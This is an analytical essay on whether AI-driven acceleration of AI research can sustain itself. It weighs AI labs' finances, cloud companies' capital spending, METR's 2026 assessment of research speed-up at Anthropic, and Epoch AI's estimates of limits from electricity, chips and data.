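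The 13 per cent figure assumes that no human task can become a bottleneck. This corresponds to an exponent of zero in the formula for combining labour and compute, the case with no ceiling. The four economists think bottlenecks matter in practice, but they show that AI could offset them by taking over new tasks fast enough. Even past the threshold, an explosion might take many decades. In one illustrative calculation without bottlenecks, full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere produce an explosion within six years.

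### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results in November. OpenAI has published no equivalent. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status of the figures |
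|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | Audited, reported by the press |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | More than $8 billion | Company's prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Company's prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | Company's prospectus, unaudited |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but little of that was cash. It had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. The notes gain value when the company does, and accounting rules treat the increase as an expense, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

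The cost of compute relative to revenue is a better indicator of whether the economic loop can pay for itself. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that these costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion for those nine months, or 57 cents per dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used.

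Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after growing by 144 per cent from the first to the second, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to compute bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts. The third quarter's costs also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

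Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames part of the slowdown on customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and expects growth to pick up again. If he is right, some of the missing revenue went to a rival, which would matter much more to Anthropic than to the industry's ability to buy chips.

To replace expensive short-term compute, Anthropic has signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments outside that total. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX are the main suppliers, and the longest contract runs to 2036.

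If Anthropic paid the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, more than its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. To keep compute spending at half of revenue, it would need sales of $180 billion a year. It would reach that in two or three quarters at the third quarter's growth rate, or in about two and a half years at 10 per cent a quarter. The commitments are therefore reasonable if growth slows gradually but dangerous if it stops. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 per cent of the $630 billion in contracts itemised in the first version of the prospectus.

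OpenAI depended much more on investors in 2025, when it spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which was more than OpenAI's total revenue. Its compute commitments for 2026 are about $50 billion, nearly four times its 2025 revenue.

### The cloud companies run out of spare cash

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta build most of the data centres, and until recently they could pay for them out of profits. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the full year total $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, so it evidently had more money than it could use.

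In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies generated $144 billion more cash from operations than they spent on property and equipment. A year later the surplus was $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, because spending had risen 93 per cent and operating cash only 24 per cent. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

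In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion.

The four companies and Oracle also borrowed, issuing $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the large cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they generate. That gap is small for companies of this size, and they can probably cover it. But from 2027 on, they would need more outside money each year if their spending grew by more than their income.

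### Extending the trend to 2030

According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times counted $410 billion of capital spending by the four companies in 2025 and, in spring 2026, $725 billion planned for that year, an increase of 77 per cent. If spending grew that fast every year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030. Starting from the companies' autumn forecasts raises the 2030 figure only slightly, to $7.3 trillion, so the growth rate matters far more than the starting point.

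The table compares that trend with two slower ones. The second row starts from $730 billion in 2026 and uses the 59 per cent growth implied by Bank of America's estimate for 2027. The third adds $320 billion every year, about as much as spending rose in 2026.

| Growth of capital spending | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Share of US GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% a year | $1.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $7.1 trillion | 18% |
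| 59% a year | $1.2 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $4.7 trillion | 12% |
| $320 billion more each year | $1.1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.0 trillion | 5% |

The last column assumes that US GDP, roughly $31 trillion in 2025, grows 5 per cent a year including inflation and reaches about $40 trillion in 2030. All private investment, including housing, is now about 18 per cent of US GDP. On the fastest trend, the four companies alone would invest about that share in 2030, or $7.1 trillion. They also build and sell abroad, and $7.1 trillion would be only about 5 per cent of world GDP. But four more years of 77 per cent growth would take their spending above US GDP, so the trend has to end by the early 2030s unless GDP grows much faster.

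Repayment is a stricter test. On the fastest trend, spending from 2027 to 2030 totals $14.7 trillion. If the equipment is useful for four years, companies have to earn back about $3.7 trillion of that in 2031. A 10 per cent return would raise this to $4.6 trillion. Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the amount somewhat, but electricity and staff raise it. If annual spending instead rises by $320 billion each year, the amount to earn back in 2031 is about $1.5 trillion before any return.

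For comparison, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services had combined revenue of $77 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $307 billion, up 59 per cent from a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2031, and Microsoft's cloud and the companies' advertising would add to that. So even the fastest trend isn't absurd for another year or two, though such fast growth rarely lasts once a business is this large.

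Cloud revenue also overstates what final customers pay, because some of it comes from AI companies spending their investors' money. When OpenAI pays Microsoft with money it has raised, Microsoft records a sale even though nobody outside the industry has yet paid for the result.

### The case for a slowdown around 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* projects the cost of a single AI training system. The largest systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion, and the author expected one costing $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He thought nobody would pay for the 2030 system unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

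Once spending on the largest systems stops growing, their computing power grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. The essay estimates that training compute will have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Some readers of the essay expected a milder slowdown. One estimated that continuing improvements in chip designs and factory output would give 1.56-fold growth a year, shortening the 22 years to about 17. Another pointed out that chip designers would lose much of their profit margin if demand stopped growing, making systems 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. The author replied that cutting avoidable margins could save only about three years. The second reader also expected progress to lag behind compute, so if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the effect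 on progress would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

Industry-wide spending growth of 77 per cent a year, combined with a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, would increase sales of computing power about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the recent growth in chip sales. If capital spending grew only as fast as the cloud companies' operating cash flow, at 24 per cent a year, sales of computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year. If spending stayed flat, they would still grow 1.4-fold.

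Basil Halperin, a co-author of both models of the economic loop, makes a broader argument in a forthcoming essay, *Running out of GDP*. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the concern as productivity growing too slowly to support continued investment in AI research. AI's share of GDP can rise from 2 per cent to 10 or 20, but after that, spending on AI can grow only about as fast as the economy. For spending to keep growing 77 per cent a year at a constant share, GDP would also have to grow 77 per cent a year. Before investors lose patience, AI would have to cause the kind of explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues describe.

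The 2026 figures are the strongest evidence against the essay's prediction of a slowdown in 2028 or 2029. When the essay appeared in spring 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about $0.8 billion a quarter, less than a twentieth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Over a four-year life, the $770 billion system of 2030 would cost about $190 billion a year. That would be more than half of Anthropic's 2030 revenue if revenue grew 50 per cent a year from its third-quarter level, and less than a fifth if it doubled every year. SpaceX already plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, nearly twice what the essay estimated the largest system of 2028 would cost.

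The revenue figures have weaknesses too. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and few of them can multiply their spending by nine again. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the five largest customers provide about a quarter of the company's revenue. But the essay's condition, that AI earn far more than it did in 2025, is now much closer to being met. A funding slowdown in 2028 is still possible, but it now depends on a sharp fall in revenue growth, whereas before it would have happened if revenue had simply not started growing quickly.

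### Why funding could stop suddenly

A company's share price depends on profits that investors expect years from now, so a small change in their expectations can change the price a lot. A standard formula values a share by dividing next year's profit per share by the gap between the return investors demand and the growth they expect. Suppose the profit is $10 a share, investors demand 10 per cent a year and they expect 7 per cent growth. The share is worth $333. If expected growth falls to 5 per cent, the share is worth $200, a fall of 40 per cent before profit has changed. A laboratory that planned to raise money by selling shares would then get 40 per cent less for the same number of shares.

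At the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in a day after reporting quarterly results. Their sales were growing, but Alphabet still lost $500 billion. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Alphabet's cloud revenue had doubled in a year, but growth in search revenue had slowed to 12 per cent because people were reading AI summaries and clicking on fewer links. AI is starting to weaken the advertising business that pays for a large part of Alphabet's investment in AI.

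Investors were still eager to fund Anthropic. Its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any company in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, in a week when the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 4.4 per cent. They seem to favour companies whose AI revenue is growing fastest over those that mainly pay for the equipment. But the second group builds the data centres that the first group rents, so weaker investor support for it could still limit everyone's compute.

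Suppliers and customers also finance each other, which would help a downturn spread. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the offering. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it compute, while Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to raise money. If chip orders fell, the chip makers would have less to invest in their customers. Laboratories would still owe payments under contracts they can't cancel, so they would have to cut spending on staff, data or new projects.

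Even a complete stop in funding would take a while to slow the growth of compute. Companies have already paid for many of the data centres that will open in 2027, and the chips would stay in use, perhaps at lower rents because fewer companies could afford them. The laboratories with the most cash might gain compute. But large sites take one to three years to build, so a year without new funding would leave a gap in new capacity that later funding could not quickly fill.

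### Using the best models in-house

The economic loop depends on better models bringing in more money. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research weakens that link, at least for a time. Suppose a laboratory uses 60 of its 100 racks of chips to serve customers and 40 for research. If it moves 20 racks to research, its research compute rises by half and its sales fall by about a third. It can continue only while money from investors or savings replaces the lost revenue.

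Investors may be willing to fund recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making it the core of the company's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Investors already fund much of the laboratories' spending, so Cunningham and colleagues want to know how a more capable model changes the cost of raising money. But investors can't easily judge a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used, so funding based on such a model depends heavily on trust.

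The link can also weaken without any decision to hold models back, because narrow gains in AI research could raise ECI scores without giving most customers a reason to pay more. In the rough calculation above, the three channels come to 1.3 if budgets rise by 7 per cent for each point, but only 0.8 if they rise by 2 per cent. Competition can weaken the link too, because laboratories collect only a small share of the value their models create, and a price war would shrink that share even if the models became more useful.

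If a company's internal AI work makes its finished models cheaper to run, the same chips can serve more customers, and sales can grow without taking compute from research. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Lower running costs may explain part of that rise, but the accounts would not distinguish them from stronger demand.

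A laboratory with large reserves doesn't depend on this year's sales. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale added about $79 billion before fees. That would cover more than three years of operation without revenue at the third quarter's rate of spending, though its compute contracts will raise its costs each year.

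## Evidence from inside Anthropic in 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records and held about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

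Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence might help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

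### A year of faster progress

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Anthropic reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog thezvi quotes METR's findings at length, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models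 make a lasting change more plausible.

The size of the change is much less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was.

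The benchmarks are also running out of hard tasks, and they mostly cover work that is easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR is also finding the research abilities of public models harder to measure. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was nearer 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and treated it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible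 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Which bottlenecks METR looked for

METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. The table combines that finding with METR's summary of its data access, which thezvi reproduces.

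| Possible bottleneck | What METR could examine | What it concluded publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Past efficiency and strength of models in each main stage of training | No significant limit seen for 12 months |
| Training compute | Figures for many areas of training | No significant limit seen; growth had not sped up |
| Experimental compute | No separate entry in the summary | No significant limit seen |
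| Data | Past improvements in data efficiency | No significant limit seen |
| Human researchers | Headcount, surveys, interviews and records of who contributed what | AI can't yet make the most important contributions alone |

Anthropic redacted the details behind the first four conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell which of those inputs came closest to running short. METR is not confident in the assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information.

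METR's finding also covers only shortages that would prevent progress. A constraint can bind while progress continues, as chips do when a laboratory has more experiments ready than it can run.

A 12-month forecast for one rich company also depends little on chip factories and power stations. Most of the large data centres that will open in that time are already under construction, and Anthropic can outbid smaller companies for chips. METR's findings are compatible with a memory shortage holding back the whole industry in 2028. METR's list does not include electricity or money.

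### How much of the acceleration came from compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If this means 80 per cent of the increase over the old pace, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

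The 80 per cent figure is a subjective judgement, and most of the evidence for it is redacted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli objected on 28 November that the figure gives AI credit for growth in research compute. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because experiments use different compute. His argument uses Greenblatt's formula:

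software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling progress by adding labour alone takes about 3.5 times the labour. In July, Kwa guessed that Anthropic's research as a whole would reach double speed at the same multiple. The next table shows how much the answer changes when research compute grows too.

| Increase in research labour | Speed with the same research compute | Speed with twice the research compute | Speed if research compute grows as much as labour |
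|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 3.5× | 2.0× | 2.7× | 3.5× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 4.8× | 10× |
| 12× | 3.9× | 5.4× | 12× |

Tadepalli argues that the last column describes what a sensible laboratory would do. When researchers have twice as many ideas ready to test, each additional chip becomes more valuable, so the laboratory buys chips or moves them from other work. If the unit price of compute stays the same however much the laboratory uses, the best choice under this formula is to increase compute by the same proportion as labour. Labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the combined gain and compute for 45 per cent. Multiplying labour's share by METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent as AI's share of the acceleration.

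One of METR's interviews supports part of this account. According to Brinsa, a researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and with AI they try far more ideas. More experiments usually need more chips. But the amount of compute Anthropic added is inferred from the amount it had an incentive to add. Research compute was also growing before October 2025, so only growth above the earlier trend can explain an acceleration.

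The result is also sensitive to the price of compute. Under the same formula, AI's share rises back above half if the price of additional compute increases by more than about 15 per cent with each doubling of research compute. Anthropic's expensive short-notice purchases in the third quarter suggest that it did face rising costs. Tadepalli is right that the 80 per cent may include a good deal of compute, but the claim that AI's share is below half is less certain.

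There is also no single correct way to divide the credit between AI and compute. If AI doubled research labour and Anthropic responded by doubling research compute, progress doubled. METR could reasonably attribute the whole gain to AI, because Anthropic would not have bought the extra chips without it. On a fixed stock of chips, however, the same AI would have raised the pace only 1.5-fold. The 1.5-fold figure is more useful for predicting the effect of a chip shortage, so Tadepalli argues that his estimate supports regulation that restricts research compute.

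Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by publishing how fast its research compute has grown. Co-founder Sam McCandlish announced on 5 November that the company planned to release, in the coming weeks, its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also defended the redactions, saying that describing exactly what drives the acceleration could give competitors a road map. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to publish a detailed figure for research compute.

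### The work that people still do

Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but staff described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

Anthropic staff also reported large gains in their own productivity. According to Anthropic, the median answer in a March poll of 130 research employees was a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. In October polls, the average answer was about twelvefold for the most capable internal model. METR considers the October polls very weak evidence because staff answered with emoji reactions on Slack and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

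It also isn't clear what "12 times as productive" means. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt strictly defines a fourfold gain as AI helping as much as letting every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including in meetings and while thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI helped that much. An engineer could honestly report a twelvefold gain on a coding task and still spend half the week on work that AI barely helps with.

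Those slower tasks can come to set the pace of research. Suppose a project takes 20 working days, with 16 spent writing code and analysing results and four spent choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 5.6 days. Making AI another ten times faster would then save less than a day and a half, while halving the time people spend on the second part would save two days.

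A researcher can supervise several such projects at once, but each needs four days of human judgement, so one person can complete only five every 20 days. Human judgement is then the binding constraint, even though it was only a fifth of the original work. Hiring would help, which fits the researcher's remark that hiring had been the biggest factor. Progress could also speed up suddenly if AI learned to make those judgements.

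Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the remaining difficulties to accumulate instead. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep improving itself, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He accepts that AI will become central to AI research, but thinks friction will break down all three conditions. More agents and more compute also bring more repetition and waste.

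Lambert's main example is the difference between improving one score and building a good model. An agent can run experiments all night to reduce a model's prediction error, but users may not find the model more useful. He says that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, particularly without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is much harder for an agent to practise than improving a single number.

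Small losses of this kind could compound quickly. If an improvement passes through five stages of development and loses a tenth of its remaining benefit at each, 59 per cent of the original gain reaches the finished model. If more complex models need ten stages, 35 per cent does.

Lambert predicted in March that progress would look more linear than exponential in retrospect. METR's result counts against him so far, because the slope of a linear trend would not double. But the result covers one year and mostly tasks with checkable answers, where Lambert expected AI to do well. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so AI may have improved more at Anthropic's research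 than at OpenAI's, or the benchmarks may exaggerate progress at both.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates the effect of better algorithms from that of growing training compute. Suppose each supplied half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of past progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it.

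Cotra next estimates how much labour faster algorithmic progress would take. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to perhaps ten times today's labour. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls, though the polls are so weak that the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

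Cotra's estimate assumes that Anthropic did not increase its research compute faster than before. If compute grew as much as labour, as Tadepalli argues, doubling or tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take only two to three times the labour, not counting any extra needed because new ideas get harder to find. AI would then be a much weaker researcher than she thinks, and would depend much more on a growing supply of chips.

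Cotra then says that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A much simpler calculation than hers shows how it could happen so fast. Anthropic has just made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Suppose its pace now doubles to four times the old rate, and doubles again after every further two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth would take six months, the following ones would take three months and then six weeks, and all the rest would fit within the same year. If the pace instead rose by a fifth each time, Anthropic would end the year at about 2.9 times the old rate.

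The faster version requires three things. First, more AI labour must keep making up for a shortage of experiments, however far labour outgrows the supply of chips. This is possible under the square-root formula, which sets no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. With the exponent of −0.4 from manufacturing and equal weights on labour and compute, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress on the same research compute would take about 22 times the labour, and no amount of labour could make progress six times as fast. Second, new models must arrive faster, although training runs and safety tests take time. Third, AI must take over the judgement that people still supply, or the researchers' own time will limit the pace.

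METR found no bottleneck, which makes the extrapolation somewhat more plausible for the coming year, but it studied research at about twice the old pace. A stock of chips adequate for that pace could be far too small for ten times that pace. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, also thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that some bottleneck might intervene.

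### Has the loop crossed the threshold?

The September calibration put the loop's strength at 0.56, below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's doubling is consistent with that, because a loop below the threshold still amplifies growth from staff and chips. If its strength s is constant, the loop eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s), which is about 2.3 at 0.56. A pace 1.9 times the old one implies a strength of about 0.47 if feedback caused the whole increase, and about 0.38 if it caused 80 per cent of it. Even a pace three times the old one would imply a strength of only 0.67.

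These calculations assume that the pace has settled. It may still be rising, and if so, the loop is stronger than they suggest. The loop could even be above the threshold, since the pace would also double on its way up in that case.

The calibration spread a fourfold productivity gain over 16 ECI points. As a rough check, spreading the twelvefold gain from the October polls over the same 16 points would give a strength of about 1.01, just over the threshold. But that range ends at Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's October model presumably scores well above it. If the range is 25 points instead, the strength falls to about 0.65. Both figures depend on the polls being accurate, which METR does not assume.

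METR's findings are therefore a reason to raise the estimate of AI's contribution to research, but they don't yet show that the process sustains itself. The pace in 2027 will be better evidence. If it stays near double the old rate while staff and chips grow as before, the loop is probably about as strong as the calibration suggested. If it climbs past three or four times the old rate without staff or chips growing faster, the calibration was too low.

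## The four constraints compared on current trends

In 2024 Epoch AI compared four possible limits on AI training: electricity, chips, data and latency (the delay when chips exchange results). It estimated the largest training run each would allow in 2030. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected electricity to run short first and chips second.

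For electricity, the calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

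Epoch AI then estimated how much power one company could get. It expected US data centre capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 per cent of its share into a single run. That gives 8 gigawatts, enough for the run with little to spare.

| Limit | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
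|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity, several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The ranges overlap so much that the ranking isn't very firm. At the low ends, data runs short before chips do.

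### What has happened since 2024

Electricity for AI has grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed. The world's AI data centres reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with roughly 22 gigawatts probably in the United States, given its share of AI chips. The chips sold in 2026 need about 20 gigawatts more there. The United States has therefore probably passed the 2030 projection of 30 gigawatts four years early.

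Shortages so far have also come in a different order. Packaging and then memory held back the whole industry from 2024 to 2026, while power was mostly a problem at particular sites. This shows that chips can run short first, but it doesn't refute the ranking, which was about a single enormous training run in 2030.

The compute used in training runs was on trend when last measured. GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used 5 to 25 times as much compute, which is consistent with the increase of about 14 times that fourfold annual growth would have produced. Too little is known about later models to extend the comparison.

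Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends current trends to 2030 but doesn't rank the constraints. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion, and finds no compelling reason for the growth to stop earlier. Several inputs have already outgrown its projections. It projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year, but the total roughly tripled in 2025. SpaceX alone plans to spend more than $200 billion on its data centres in 2027.

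According to the same report, the largest training runs use only about 2.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power while they are under way, so they can grow faster than the stock of chips for some time. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the chip stock grows 2.5-fold, that share rises 1.8-fold a year. The 2024 study assumed that one company could use 10 to 40 per cent of the available chips for a run. The largest runs would reach that range between about 2028 and 2030, after which they could grow only as fast as the chip stock.

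Both studies cover how large a training run can get, not whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A laboratory might have enough chips for a run of 2 × 10^29 operations but too few for experiments. It might also speed up its research without training a larger model. *AI in 2030* mentions substantial automation of AI research only as something that could break its trends, alongside supply bottlenecks, changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation.

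### Growth, lead times and dates

Training-run size is therefore a poor scale for comparing the constraints on the feedback loop, so the next table uses yearly growth and dates. It splits data into text and practice tasks, and the supply chain into chips and electricity, because the lead times within each pair differ so much.

| Input | Supply growth a year | Demand growth a year | Lead time for more | Can AI labour relieve it? | Could bind from | Evidence |
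|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: human text | 1.07× | 2.7× | Nobody can order more | Partly, by filtering text and writing checkable text | 2028, if developers reuse text | Moderate |
| Data: practice tasks | Unknown | Unknown | Months, or years for research judgement | Yes for code, hardly for judgement | 2026 | Weak |
| Compute for research | 3× to 4× (OpenAI, all compute) | Agent use up 62% in one month | Days to rent, half a year to buy | Partly, through cheaper and better experiments | 2026 | Moderate |
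| Supply chain: chips and memory | 2.5× | 4× (leading laboratories) | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4 to 5 to build one | Little before 2029 | 2025 | Strong |
| Supply chain: electricity | 1.3× (US data centres) | 1.8× (new AI chips) | 1 to 3 years for a site, 4 to 5 for a grid connection | Paperwork yes, construction little | 2027 | Moderate |
| Money | 1.2× (cloud companies' operating cash) | 1.8× (their capital spending) | Weeks | Yes, if customers pay for better models | 2027 | Strong for 2026, weak after |

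The figure for growth in the supply of text is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the web would expand by 50 per cent by 2030. The figure for demand is the recent growth of training datasets given in *AI in 2030*. The factory lead times are from an Epoch AI essay, which puts the wait for new manufacturing equipment, mostly ASML's, at 12 to 18 months before installation.

Demand for text is outgrowing supply by a factor of about 2.5 a year, compared with 1.6 for chips and 1.4 to 1.5 for electricity and money. Text still doesn't run out first, because developers can train on the same text several times. The memory industry had no similar spare supply, because AI companies were already buying more than 90 per cent of the type of memory they needed most.

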